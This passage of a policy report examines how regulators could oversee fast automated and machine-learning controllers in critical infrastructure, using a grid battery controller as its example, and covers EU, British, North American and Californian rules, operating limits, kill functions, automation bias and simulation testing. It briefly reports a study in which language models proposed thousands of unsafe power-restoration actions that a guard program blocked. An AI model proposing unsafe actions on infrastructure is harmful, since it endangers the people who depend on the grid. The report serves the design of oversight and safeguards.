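| Authority to act | Gives information | Acts without approval | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | Staff can correct errors cheaply | Nobody can undo the damage | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reach | One site | The whole grid | 3 | 3 | 3 |
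| Dependence on other systems | Works alone | Many systems use its output or react to the same conditions | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Change | Less than once a year | Monthly or more often | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | | | 13 | 13 | 18 |

The battery controller ranks first, as expected. A fixed-rule version that rarely changed would score 1 for change and 16 overall, so it would still rank first. Machine learning adds to the risk here, but most of the score comes from what the controller can do and how quickly it can act.

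The tie between the forecast and the recommendation shows the weakness of adding scores. The forecast gets its points from its reach, many users and monthly retraining. A bad forecast usually makes staff buy too much or too little reserve, which they have hours to correct, while a bad recommendation could overload a line within minutes. A regulator should therefore sort systems by the first two factors before it looks at the total. Any system that acts without approval and has a time to harm shorter than the intervention time goes into the top group. Systems that recommend specific actions, or that act alone but leave time for correction, go into a middle group. The rest need only an inventory entry and ordinary periodic review. The regulator can then use the totals to decide which system to examine first within a group.

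Some scores will be uncertain, especially those for time to harm. If the regulator assumes the worse score until the operator produces evidence for a better one, the operator has a reason to run a drill or a simulation.

A system can also change groups while its code stays the same. If the operator connects the forecast directly to a program that instructs power stations, the forecast's authority score rises from 1 to 3, and a mistake that staff once had hours to notice could take effect in minutes. An engineer who receives 60 recommendations in an hour has a minute for each and may start approving them without reading them, which also gives the tool more authority than its design suggests.

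### The EU's AI Act

A regulator can use ranking to decide where to look, but it can demand only what the law allows. The European Union has the most detailed AI legislation. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI systems intended as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Financial markets are not on that list, and railways and aircraft come under separate safety laws.

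Much depends on the phrase "safety component". As adopted in 2024, the Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The second half of this definition seems wide enough to include the battery controller. However, recital 55, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

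On the narrow reading, a model that disconnects overloaded lines would count, but a model that dispatches power stations might not, because a grid cannot work without dispatch. That would be strange, since the dispatch model could do more damage. The battery controller is a borderline case because it protects the grid's frequency but is also part of how the grid normally works. The demand forecast would probably not count.

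The Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so these duties would not apply to the fixed-rule version of the battery controller, even with a time to harm of 4 seconds. Companies can also treat a listed system as not high-risk if it does something minor, such as a preparatory task, and poses no significant risk, but they must document that judgement.

For systems that do count as high-risk, three duties matter most for fast decisions:

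- **Logging.** The system must record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to identify risky situations and support monitoring. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months. In that time the battery controller would make almost 4 million decisions.
- **Human oversight.** The developer must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, override it and stop it safely. The company using it must assign people with suitable training and authority. Nobody has to approve each action, so the Act generally allows supervisory control, in which a system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it.
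- **Incident reporting.** The developer must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and ten days if someone has died.

The two-day limit may apply less often than it seems. A company could argue that a six-hour blackout was a reversible disruption because engineers restored the supply. Unless somebody died, the longer limit would then apply, but only if the blackout caused serious harm to health, property or the environment. A stop button may satisfy the wording of the oversight duty without preventing harm from the battery controller, because the engineer needs 120 seconds to decide to press it. A good safety assessment would reveal that problem, but for infrastructure the Act generally lets developers assess their own compliance without an outside body.

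None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply to the listed uses, including infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts, from 2 August 2028. The European Commission had argued for more time because the technical standards that companies need were late.

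The sixteen-month delay can affect oversight long after it ends, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline. A company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years under the older rules. A regulator would have to decide whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change in design.

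### Great Britain's licences and guidance

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Energy companies must follow the conditions in their licences and the industry codes those licences require them to join, whatever software they use. Some conditions are prescriptive and others state a general aim, such as having adequate operational capability. Ofgem considers this framework appropriate for AI, though it says its approach may change as the technology does. It can fine a company up to 10% of turnover for breaking a relevant condition, and a company cannot excuse a breach by blaming its AI.

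These duties are strong where they apply, but they apply to the licence holder rather than the software. In Great Britain, a generating station supplying less than 50 MW can usually operate without a generation licence, and the law treats a battery as a form of generation. If the 400 MW of batteries were split across ten 40 MW sites, every site could be exempt even though one controller runs them all. NESO's contracts and the technical rules for connecting to the grid would still bind the owners, but Ofgem would have less direct authority over the company that makes the decisions.

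The UK government plans to close part of this gap. Its *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)* consultation sets out a licence for companies that control electricity demand remotely. After a 12-month transition, certain kinds of load control would be an offence without a licence, and load controllers would have to meet cyber security requirements. The government planned to open applications by the end of 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also extend cyber duties to companies able to control at least 300 MW through smart appliances. Both measures regulate what a company can do to the grid, so they would apply whether its software uses a fixed rule or a neural network. Licence applications would also help Ofgem start an inventory.

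Ofgem's May 2026 guidance adds good practice for AI. It warns that a malfunction in AI that controls equipment such as batteries could damage connected systems or cause cascading shutdowns. It recommends a risk assessment, guardrails that keep the system in a safe state, and training so that operators can recognise a malfunction and intervene. This advice is sound, but it contains no thresholds. A battery company could follow it carefully without comparing how quickly a malfunction could cause harm with how quickly its operators could intervene.

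Ofgem's *AI assurance* (2026), a call for input that ran from 17 June to 12 August, came closer to addressing the problem. Ofgem noted that energy systems need decisions in real time or close to it, and that failures can spread between connected systems. It said the difficulties companies may face include limited methods for monitoring AI performance in real time and no shared view of what evidence is sufficient. It also asked how rigorous assurance should be for safety-critical uses, but introduced no new requirements.

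At that stage, Ofgem expected to consult formally in early 2027 if it found a strong case for guidance. It has since moved faster, and its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* proposes good practice guidance on assurance. Such guidance can explain how to meet a licence condition, but it does not create one. Its effect on the battery controller will depend on whether Ofgem links it to enforceable duties.

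### Reliability standards in North America

The United States has a third arrangement. NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the companies that own and operate the main grid, and FERC can impose penalties of more than $1 million per violation per day. Most of the standards specify a result or a procedure and do not mention the type of software. One requires grid operators to have a separate monitor that warns staff if their alarm software stops working, as it did in Ohio in 2003. Another covers automatic schemes that disconnect equipment after a fault. Both apply equally to fixed rules and trained models.

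This neutrality avoids arguments about what counts as AI. The standards also apply to fairly small plants. Since May 2026, NERC's registration rules have covered owners of solar, wind and battery plants with a capacity of 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) or more that connect at 60 kilovolts or above. Ten 40 MW battery sites would probably all be covered, whereas each could operate without a generation licence in Great Britain.

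Neutral standards can still miss problems particular to trained models. NERC's cyber standards require owners of the more important control systems to authorise and record software changes, but those checks concern security. A retrained model could pass them all and still make worse decisions than the previous version, because owners do not have to show that it performs well in rare grid conditions.

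Neither NERC nor FERC has created a reliability standard specifically for AI in grid control. NERC has published a white paper on machine learning in real-time operations, and FERC holds an annual technical conference on market software where researchers present such tools, but neither activity creates binding requirements. NERC's most urgent AI-related work concerns data centres as users of electricity, including the proposals that it and PJM sent to FERC in November 2026. This priority is reasonable because data centres have already disconnected thousands of megawatts, while no machine learning controller is known to have done so.

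### California's approval rule

California's *Senate Bill No. 833* (2025), by Senator Jerry McNerney, took a much stricter approach. It would have required people to monitor AI in critical infrastructure in real time and to "review and approve any plan or action" before the system carried it out. This prior approval would have applied to every action, however small. The bill did not become law, but the version of 26 March 2025 is useful for considering whether such a rule could work.

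Requiring a person to approve every instruction would not work for the battery controller. It issues 21,600 instructions a day, so at 10 seconds each, approving a day's instructions would take 60 hours of work. Each approval would also come too late, because the controller would have taken two newer readings of the grid frequency in the meantime. Under such a requirement, the operator would have to stop using the controller or approve instructions without reading them.

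The bill addressed part of this problem by making an exception for an existing automated decision system that is critical to state infrastructure, if human oversight would cause "an immediate pause that would destabilize that system". Because the exception covered only existing systems, an operator could keep an old controller but could not replace it with a safer one that worked at the same speed. The exception also removed the duty to monitor along with the duty to approve, so the fastest systems, where a mistake does most damage, would have been subject only to the bill's annual assessment.

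The bill was also narrower than its title suggests, because it defined an operator as a state agency in charge of critical infrastructure. It might have covered a state agency that runs pumps and dams, but it would not have covered private companies such as Pacific Gas and Electric, which run much of California's electricity network.

Prior approval makes more sense for slower decisions. An engineer can approve a plan to close a transmission line tomorrow, or a change to a controller's operating limits. If the bill had allowed a person to approve operating limits in advance and required a tested automatic stop, it could have applied to the battery controller without an exception. A generous reading of "plan or action" might have allowed advance approval of limits, but the word "any" makes that reading difficult.

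### Whether existing rules are enough

Most published views from the British energy industry favour existing rules. When Ofgem was preparing the first version of its guidance, Energy UK (2025) argued that companies should not face compliance action solely for failing to follow it, because it was a toolkit to help them comply. Energy UK also supported what it understood to be Ofgem's plan to take no action where the risk to customers is low. Frontier Economics opposes a new regime until evidence shows the need for one. Buckley says that existing sector regulators should govern AI using the incident reporting they already have, and that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill should not be used for this purpose.

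Energy UK and techUK represent companies that would bear the cost of new rules, but their argument has some merit. Ofgem similarly argues that prescriptive rules would have to anticipate every eventuality, and that AI changes too quickly for that. Experience in the EU and California supports this argument. EU lawmakers wrote detailed duties, then postponed them when the standards were not ready. California's drafters wrote a simple rule that could not work for fast systems and had to exempt them.

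The case for new rules is that general duties leave gaps. A fine after a blackout may encourage care, but it does not specify what evidence a company should collect beforehand, and Ofgem found no shared view of what evidence is enough. Firmer rules also have support within the sector. Ofgem's decision on a planned AI sandbox (Ofgem, 2026) reports that respondents wanted more rigorous requirements for uses that affect critical infrastructure.

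Frontier Economics' condition is also hard to meet in practice. Evidence that new rules are needed would come largely from knowing which fast systems exist, how they fail and which companies share a supplier. Waiting for that evidence is reasonable only if somebody is collecting it, and without a duty to report, a regulator has to rely on companies that may not know the answers themselves.

The two sides are closer on this point than their general positions suggest. Buckley wants the government and regulators to map where AI is used in critical infrastructure and who is responsible for it. She also wants criteria for deciding when AI-supported decisions need extra safeguards. A duty limited to those two things would answer much of the objection to prescriptive rules. Any company whose software can act without approval, and could cause harm before staff can intervene, would have to declare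 it, whatever method the software used. The company would update its declaration whenever the software's authority, supplier or version changed, and guidance could cover the rest.

The battery company would have to fill in nine rows and revise them after each monthly retraining, which would take far less work than approving 21,600 instructions a day. The main weakness is that companies would have a reason to overestimate their time to harm, since a longer figure would take them out of the top group. A battery owner may also not know how quickly frequency could fall after a large power station fails. The regulator would need to check that figure with the grid operator, which has the data to calculate it.

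## Limiting what a system may do without human approval

Once the battery company has declared its controller, the regulator must decide what the controller may do in the two minutes before anyone can stop it. Operating limits define when a system may act without human approval and what actions it may take. The company usually proposes these limits because it knows the equipment, and the regulator checks what could still go wrong within them.

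Limits work best when they are built into a separate, simple device that the main controller cannot change. Engineers can test such a device thoroughly even when the controller is a neural network whose behaviour they can test only in a sample of cases. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* cites ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that covers this use of non-AI safety functions with AI-controlled equipment.

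### Five kinds of limit

| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted conditions | Decisions in situations the developer never tested | The system is unavailable in unusual conditions, when a good decision may be worth most | A faulty sensor shows normal conditions, or no sensor measures what is unusual |
| Cap on the size or rate of actions | An error that grows faster than staff can respond | A slower response in a real emergency | Many small steps add up, or several companies reach their caps together |
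| Automatic stop | Further wrong actions after a warning sign | Lost service after false alarms | It acts too late, has no connection to the equipment, or stops many systems at once |
| Fallback controller | A gap in service after a stop | A second system to build, maintain and test | It shares a sensor, a power supply or a fault with the main system |
| Manual operation | Complete loss of control when the automatic methods fail | Staff, training and regular practice | Too few people, or people out of practice, face too many decisions |

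The hardest limit to write for a trained model is the one on the conditions in which it may act without human approval. A developer can state the range of each input in the training data, such as frequencies from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz and battery charge from 10% to 90%. But the data may contain no case in which frequency and charge were both low. A limit that checks each input separately would still let the model act when both are low, even though nobody knows how it would behave.

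An automatic stop needs information that doesn't come from the controller. If a fault makes the battery controller charge when it should discharge, its own status report may still show "discharging". A stop that reads a separate power meter would detect the error.

### A cap for the battery controller

The controller sends 30 instructions in the 120 seconds that the engineer needs to intervene. If each instruction can change the batteries' combined output by at most 10 MW, a fault could build up an error of 300 MW. With a cap of 2 MW, the error could reach 60 MW. Great Britain normally holds enough fast reserve to cover the loss of its largest generator or cable, which is well over 1,000 MW, so the grid could absorb either error under normal conditions. However, two other companies of the same size use the same software, and if all three received the same bad update, the errors could total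 900 MW with the 10 MW cap or 180 MW with the 2 MW cap.

A regulator can work backwards from the largest error that the grid can tolerate:

cap per instruction = tolerable error × time between instructions ÷ intervention time.

If the grid operator decides that this company may cause an error of at most 120 MW, the cap is 120 MW × 4 seconds ÷ 120 seconds, or 4 MW. If a drill shows that staff need 180 seconds to respond instead of 120, the cap falls to about 2.7 MW. Responding faster raises the cap, so the company has a reason to improve.

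A tight cap slows the response to an emergency. Suppose a large power station fails and the grid needs all 400 MW from the batteries. Without a cap, the controller can order the full amount in its next instruction, within 4 seconds. With a 10 MW cap it needs 40 instructions, or 160 seconds, and with a 2 MW cap 200 instructions, or more than 13 minutes. In the earlier example of a badly weakened grid, frequency took about 4 seconds to reach the level at which relays disconnect customers. By then the batteries would have added 10 MW or 2 MW, and neither would make much difference. Over two minutes, the controller can add 240 MW less under the 2 MW cap than under the 10 MW cap, whether its instructions are right or wrong.

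A cap that depends on the state of the grid avoids much of this loss. Between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz, the controller could change output by only 2 MW at a time. Below 49.8 hertz, it could increase discharge at full speed but could not charge, and above 50.2 hertz the reverse would apply. This limit would have blocked the most dangerous fault in the earlier example, in which the batteries charged at 400 MW while frequency was falling.

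The new limit depends heavily on the frequency reading. If the meter wrongly shows 50.3 hertz during a shortage, the limit blocks the discharge that the grid needs and allows full-speed charging. Using the middle reading from three separate meters would protect against one faulty meter. The controller could also respond too strongly, adding 400 MW when the grid needs 100 MW. The 2 MW cap would then stop it from reducing its output quickly once frequency had passed 49.8 hertz, so the limit needs a faster rate for such corrections. Each exception makes the limit more useful but harder to test, and a regulator should be wary of a limit with a dozen exceptions.

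### Limits on automated trading

Brokers have worked under limits like these for more than a decade. In the United States, the Market Access Rule, which Knight Capital broke, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or let customers trade through them. *Market Access*, a guide from FINRA, which supervises American brokers, says the rule is meant to control risks to the broker, other traders and the financial system.

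The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), requires controls that reject any order that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject apparent duplicates and orders of abnormal price or size. A limit on total exposure is essential because a limit on the size of each order does not restrict how many orders are sent. Knight Capital's faulty program sent millions of mostly small orders, which a size limit would have let through.

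Brokers must keep these financial controls under their "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. A broker may hand some other compliance checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the final client, but the first broker stays responsible. The same principle would suit the battery company, which could let its software supplier change the model but keep sole control of the cap.

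The rule contains no figures, so each broker chooses thresholds that are "appropriate" and controls that are "reasonably designed". According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the chief executive certifies the controls each year on the basis of the firm's periodic tests. Letting brokers choose their own controls allows one rule to cover small and very large brokers, but it also allows a firm to certify a weak control, as Knight did.

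The EU's rules are more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Britain kept the regulation after leaving the EU, and the markets regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), publishes the current British version. Before using an algorithm, a firm must limit the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it can build up and the number of markets it can reach. Automatic checks must then block orders outside a set price range, unusually large orders and excessive numbers of messages.

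The standards also require a limit on repetition, which the battery controller lacks. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. A similar rule could stop the battery controller after five consecutive increases in charging. With each increase capped at 10 MW, the error would then stop at 50 MW after about 20 seconds, however long the engineer took to respond. The rule would also stop the controller unnecessarily on some days when the grid needed six increases in a row.

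In case the automatic checks fail, the firm must have a "kill" function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in every market. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client sent each order, so that staff can cancel only the faulty ones. The kill function cannot reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would have stopped the losses from growing but would still have owned the unwanted shares. The standards therefore require firms to plan how they would manage the positions left after a shutdown.

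The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both watch the algorithm in real time. The risk team cannot report to the trader, who might hesitate to stop a profitable strategy. Under the European Union's separate standards for trading venues, real-time alerts must come within five seconds to be effective. For the battery company, an alert that fast would reduce the time to notice a fault from 30 seconds to 5, and the whole intervention from 120 seconds to 95. The controller would still send about 24 instructions in that time, so a 10 MW cap on each would allow a total error of about 240 MW.

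Every year the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and approval process. The risk team writes a report, internal auditors check it where the firm has them, and senior managers approve it. This review covers the limits and stops rather than individual trades. The firm's systems must also withstand twice the highest message traffic and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This requirement is easy to check, but it may be too lenient after six quiet months, when twice the peak could still be less than the load on an ordinary bad day.

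Exchanges also limit trading across the whole market. American exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7%, halt it for another 15 minutes at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. A mechanism that China introduced in January 2016 fared much worse. It paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day at 7%. Because the two levels were so close, investors had a strong reason to sell quickly after the pause. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the mechanism.

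Trading halts in individual shares can also interact badly. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Traders could not value some funds reliably while shares in those funds were not trading, and several funds fell much further than the shares they held. A regulator should therefore test how automatic stops work together, even if each one works well alone.

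### Remedial action schemes on the North American grid

Trading firms approve their own algorithms, but North American rules require approval from outside the company for some automatic grid controls. These controls, called remedial action schemes, detect conditions that engineers have specified in advance and correct them automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or customers. Suppose two lines carry a power station's output, and neither can carry all of it alone. If one fails, the scheme cuts the station's output before the other overheats. Henneberg and Erwin, in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, counted 552 schemes in North America in about 2016, just over half of them in the west.

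NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of standard PRC-012-2, sets these steps:

| Step | Who does it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review a scheme before it starts, changes its function or retires | Reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a region | Four months, or another agreed schedule |
| Check that the scheme still works on the changing grid | Planning coordinator, which studies the future grid | At least every five years |
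| Analyse each operation, and each failure to operate | Owner | 120 days, or another agreed schedule |
| Submit a plan to correct any deficiency | Owner | Six months |
| Test how the scheme functions | Owner | At least every six years, or twelve if its impact is limited |
| Update the regional database of schemes | Reliability coordinator | At least every 12 months |

The owner cannot start a new scheme until it has resolved every reliability problem the coordinator finds. NERC chose the coordinator as reviewer because the coordinator oversees the widest area and is less likely to have a stake in the outcome. It can see how one scheme might affect another, which a company reviewing only its own scheme could easily miss.

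The standard covers both failing to act and acting at the wrong time. Except for limited-impact schemes, a scheme must still protect the grid if one of its components fails. If one faulty component sets the scheme off by mistake, the grid must remain stable, without a cascade of failures.

Improving on one of these requirements can worsen the other. Suppose a single detector has a 1% chance of missing a real event and a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the owner adds another detector and lets either one trigger the scheme, the chance of a miss falls to 0.01%, but the chance of a false alarm rises to almost 2%. With three detectors, two of which must agree, both chances fall to about 0.03%. Henneberg and Erwin mention this two-out-of-three voting as one suitable design. The calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently, so voting would not protect against a software fault common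 to all three.

Even mature rules take a long time to produce evidence. NERC's board adopted the standard in May 2016, and it took effect on 1 January 2021. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026) lists 1 January 2026 as the deadline for the first five-year evaluations of existing schemes and 1 January 2027 for the first six-year tests. The deadline for those tests is therefore more than ten years after the standard's adoption, although earlier rules also required some testing.

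The battery controller would probably not count as a remedial action scheme, because NERC's definition excludes ordinary generator controls such as automatic generation control. But the standard is a useful model for it, except in its treatment of changes. An owner needs new approval to change a scheme's logic, unless the change corrects an error, but does not need approval to change a threshold. For example, if a scheme activates when two lines carry more than 500 MW, the owner can lower that figure to 450 MW without a new review.

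The distinction between moving thresholds and changing logic makes little sense for a neural network, whose logic consists entirely of numbers. Monthly retraining might change millions of them. If the regulator treated this as moving thresholds, the company could completely change the controller's behaviour without approval. If the regulator treated each retraining as new logic and took four months to review it, the company would always be running a version at least four months old, with four reviews under way at any time.

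Combining the two regimes would be better. An outside body would approve the cap, the automatic stop and the fallback, and any changes to them. Within those limits, the company could test and authorise its own retrained models, as trading firms do, and record who approved each version. This works only if the limits keep the grid safe even when the model is wrong. Where they cannot, an outside body also needs to review each new model.

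### Approval, supervision and automation within limits

Prior approval, supervisory control and full automation differ mainly in when a person decides. Under prior approval, a person decides before each action, and under supervisory control, once the action is under way. Under full automation, people decide much earlier, when they design and approve the limits. The battery controller could use all three. It could act automatically every 4 seconds while a person supervises it over minutes for slow errors, and any change to the cap could require prior approval.

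*Resilience Meets Autonomy* proposes four oversight modes for infrastructure AI along similar lines:

- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts alone within safety constraints, for example to balance a grid in milliseconds.
- **Human on the loop:** a person supervises and can take control, as in predictive maintenance and steady operation.
- **Human in the loop:** a person must approve high-consequence actions, such as restoring service after a failure.
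- **Human in command:** people set goals, safety limits and rules for escalation, especially in a crisis.

The proposal sensibly allows one system to switch between several modes, but the paper is conceptual and includes no control-room trial of them. Its categories also overlap in a way that could mislead a regulator. A battery controller on a calm day belongs to "steady operation", which suggests human supervision, but it acts every 4 seconds. A crisis calls for human command, but protection systems also have to act fastest then. A regulator should therefore choose the mode for each action based on the time available rather than the general type of situation.

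American grid bodies have mostly favoured leaving decisions to humans when they discuss AI. NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations treated machine learning as support for operators. Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) put this more bluntly in a presentation, *Digital Twin + AI*: "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI". The tools that ERCOT proposed in 2025 were also advisory, and Texas RE (2026), which checks compliance with NERC's standards in Texas, still defined AI partly by its support for human decisions.

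Requiring human approval is reasonable for advice that an operator has several minutes to consider. But the requirement does not address how many recommendations one person can judge properly, and power grids already rely on hundreds of remedial action schemes that no operator approves at the moment they act.

### How well people catch bad advice

Experiments give good reason to doubt that a person will reliably correct a machine. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and some without. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who watched the gauges unaided. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable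 gauges showed it was wrong.

Training does not remove the problem, although students may be easier to mislead than professionals. In a 2005 study by Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman, experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. The tool helped when it was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without it. Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved routine work but made people worse at handling its failures. The harm was most likely once a system moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

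There is much less evidence from electricity control rooms. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested a neural network that recommends how to prevent overloads if a piece of grid equipment fails. They measured how long the operator took, how many changes the operator made to the grid and how far equipment remained outside its limits. They also used heart-rate readings and questionnaires to assess workload and trust. The study offers a useful way to measure reliance on advice, but it cannot show how often grid operators reject bad advice because it had only one pilot participant.

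Better design may help operators judge what they are asked to approve. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, which it calls the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. GridOptions shows evidence for and against several options instead of giving one recommendation to accept or reject. The paper also describes a proposed assistant that would warn operators in advance when it was unsure how to act. Both ideas are promising because the first gives operators evidence to weigh and the second gives them more time to decide. However, the paper reports no trial in which operators faced deliberately bad options, and advance warnings would not help when a model is confident and wrong.

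A nominal human overseer adds no protection if harm occurs before the person can act, if all the information on the screen comes from the faulty system, if decisions arrive too quickly to examine, or if the person lacks the authority to stop the system. An overseer can also cause more errors than they prevent. Suppose one in 10,000 recommendations is wrong, and an engineer catches 60% of the wrong ones but also rejects one in 1,000 good ones. For every 10,000 recommendations, the engineer prevents 0.6 errors on average and wrongly rejects about ten good recommendations. The review may still be worthwhile if the prevented errors are far more serious, but a company would need to show that.

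The EU's oversight duties require capable people with real authority, but this covers only some of these conditions. A regulator should also ask for a drill in which staff receive some deliberately wrong recommendations without knowing which ones. If staff catch few of them, or catch them too late, the company should set the system's limits on the assumption that no one is supervising it.

### When stopping causes the harm

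Stopping the battery controller is safe on a calm afternoon but can be dangerous when the grid depends on the batteries. Suppose they are discharging at 400 MW, frequency is 49.5 hertz and no other reserve is left. If the automatic stop disconnects them, the grid loses 400 MW. With the same grid figures as before, frequency falls by about 0.083 hertz per second and reaches 48.8 hertz in a little over 8 seconds. Relays then start to disconnect customers, even though the stop worked as designed.

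American data centres have already shown how sudden disconnection can threaten a grid. In May 2026, ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) told grid companies in its region about a NERC alert listing seven essential actions on data centres and similar loads. NERC had seen customers cut their demand and large oscillations develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. The alert was at NERC's highest level and came 22 months after the first large disconnection. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) dates an earlier, lower-level alert to September 2025.

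The alert binds companies registered with NERC, but most data centres are not registered. In July 2026, as Coyne reports, FERC ordered NERC to write reliability standards for these loads and to set criteria for registering their owners, both by 31 December. A regulator may therefore need legal authority over whoever owns an automatic stop, even if that owner supplies no electricity.

The trading and grid rules both address the harm that removing automation can cause. The FCA's version of the EU standards requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to test their continuity arrangements every year. PRC-012-2 requires a review before an owner retires a remedial action scheme, as it does before a new one starts.

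Switching the batteries to a simpler controller is usually a better response. Under one fixed rule, they would supply nothing at 50 hertz, 200 MW at 49.75 hertz and the full 400 MW at 49.5 hertz or below, and would charge in the same proportions above 50 hertz. The rule would not use prices or forecasts, so it would earn the company less and might leave some batteries nearly empty. But an engineer could calculate the correct output for any frequency and compare it with the actual output.

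The fallback needs its own test because it may stand idle for years and develop a fault that nobody notices. Suppose it has a 2% chance each year of developing such a fault. If the company tests it every six years, as PRC-012-2 requires for most remedial action schemes, it will be broken about 6% of the time on average. Annual testing reduces that to about 1%. PRC-012-2 also lets a remedial action scheme's correct operation in a real event count as a test of the parts that operated, but a fallback that never takes over has no such operations to count.

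A realistic test would cover the switch during full discharge, during full charging, with nearly empty batteries, and after the loss of a frequency meter or communication link. Engineers would time the switch and measure any jump in power. Texas RE describes a draft NERC guideline that recommends periodic tests for solar, wind and battery plants, with special attention to complex plant controls and how they fail. Such tests cost money and carry some risk, so the company can begin at one 40 MW site rather than with all 400 MW.

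If the fallback also fails, staff have to run the batteries themselves. Manual operation has to be much simpler, such as holding each site at a fixed output that the grid operator requests. The company needs to know how many sites one engineer can handle and how long the batteries can sustain that output. Batteries storing 400 MWh, for example, would be empty after an hour at 400 MW. The grid operator would have to find replacement reserve before then, and should take part in the drill.

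## Testing a system in simulation before it acts

The limits on the battery controller depend on assumptions about how it will behave when a power station fails, a meter breaks or a communication link drops out. Causing those events on a live grid to test those assumptions would be unsafe, but the company can run the controller against a computer model of the grid. The regulator then has to judge how far the results apply to the real grid.

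### The procedure in order

1. State a claim that could turn out to be false. "The controller is safe" is too vague. A better claim is that, after the sudden loss of any one power station, the controller reaches its contracted output within 10 seconds and never increases charging while frequency is below 49.8 hertz.
2. Choose a simulator that can represent the claim. This one concerns seconds, so a simulator that calculates the state of the grid every five minutes is no use.
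3. Check the simulator against recorded events. Engineers enter the state of the grid just before a past power station failure, run the simulator and compare its frequency curve with the recording. They should use events that nobody used to tune the simulator.
4. Select the scenarios. They should include ordinary days, rare combinations such as a large failure when the batteries are nearly empty, and hostile cases such as an attacker sending false frequency readings.
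5. Fix the pass criteria before anybody sees a result, including which kinds of failure rule the controller out however rare they are.
6. Run the tests on the exact version that the company will install, both with and without its operating limits.
7. Examine every failure and near miss. Once engineers have fixed a fault, they need new scenarios, because they have now seen the old ones.
8. Repeat the tests after each change to the model, including each monthly retraining.

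Tests without the limits are important because effective limits can hide a model's unsafe decisions. In *FLARE* (2026), language models proposed ways to restore power on a simulated local network, and a guard program checked each proposal. The guard rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. No unsafe action reached the simulated network, so a test that counted only completed actions would have found no safety failures.

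NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, has followed most of this procedure. Air traffic controllers still choose the instructions themselves, although software warns them of possible conflicts. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, adapted the exams from a five-month course for new controllers that follows Civil Aviation Authority requirements. They tested two programs, a fixed-rule system called Hawk and an optimiser called Falcon. Neither was a trained model, but the method would also work for trained models.

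To check the simulator, the team entered instructions that human trainees had given in past exercises and compared the simulated flight paths with the recorded ones. Instructors accepted errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles sideways or 500 feet vertically, half the distances that controllers must keep between aircraft. In the three exam exercises, between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and staff checked the others by hand. The developers could practise on about 30 training exercises but could not see the exam exercises.

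Instructors watched three half-hour runs of each program and graded its safety, controlling, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then made the final judgement. In January 2025, both programs failed in most areas. The developers revised Hawk using the assessor's comments, and in August it passed in every area except safety.

The safety result depends on the pass criterion. Hawk kept the aircraft far enough apart throughout, so an automatic count of violations would have been zero. But the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation. Trainees must learn to leave aircraft on paths that stay safe without further instructions. A test of the battery controller could likewise check how close the grid came to disconnecting customers, as well as whether it did.

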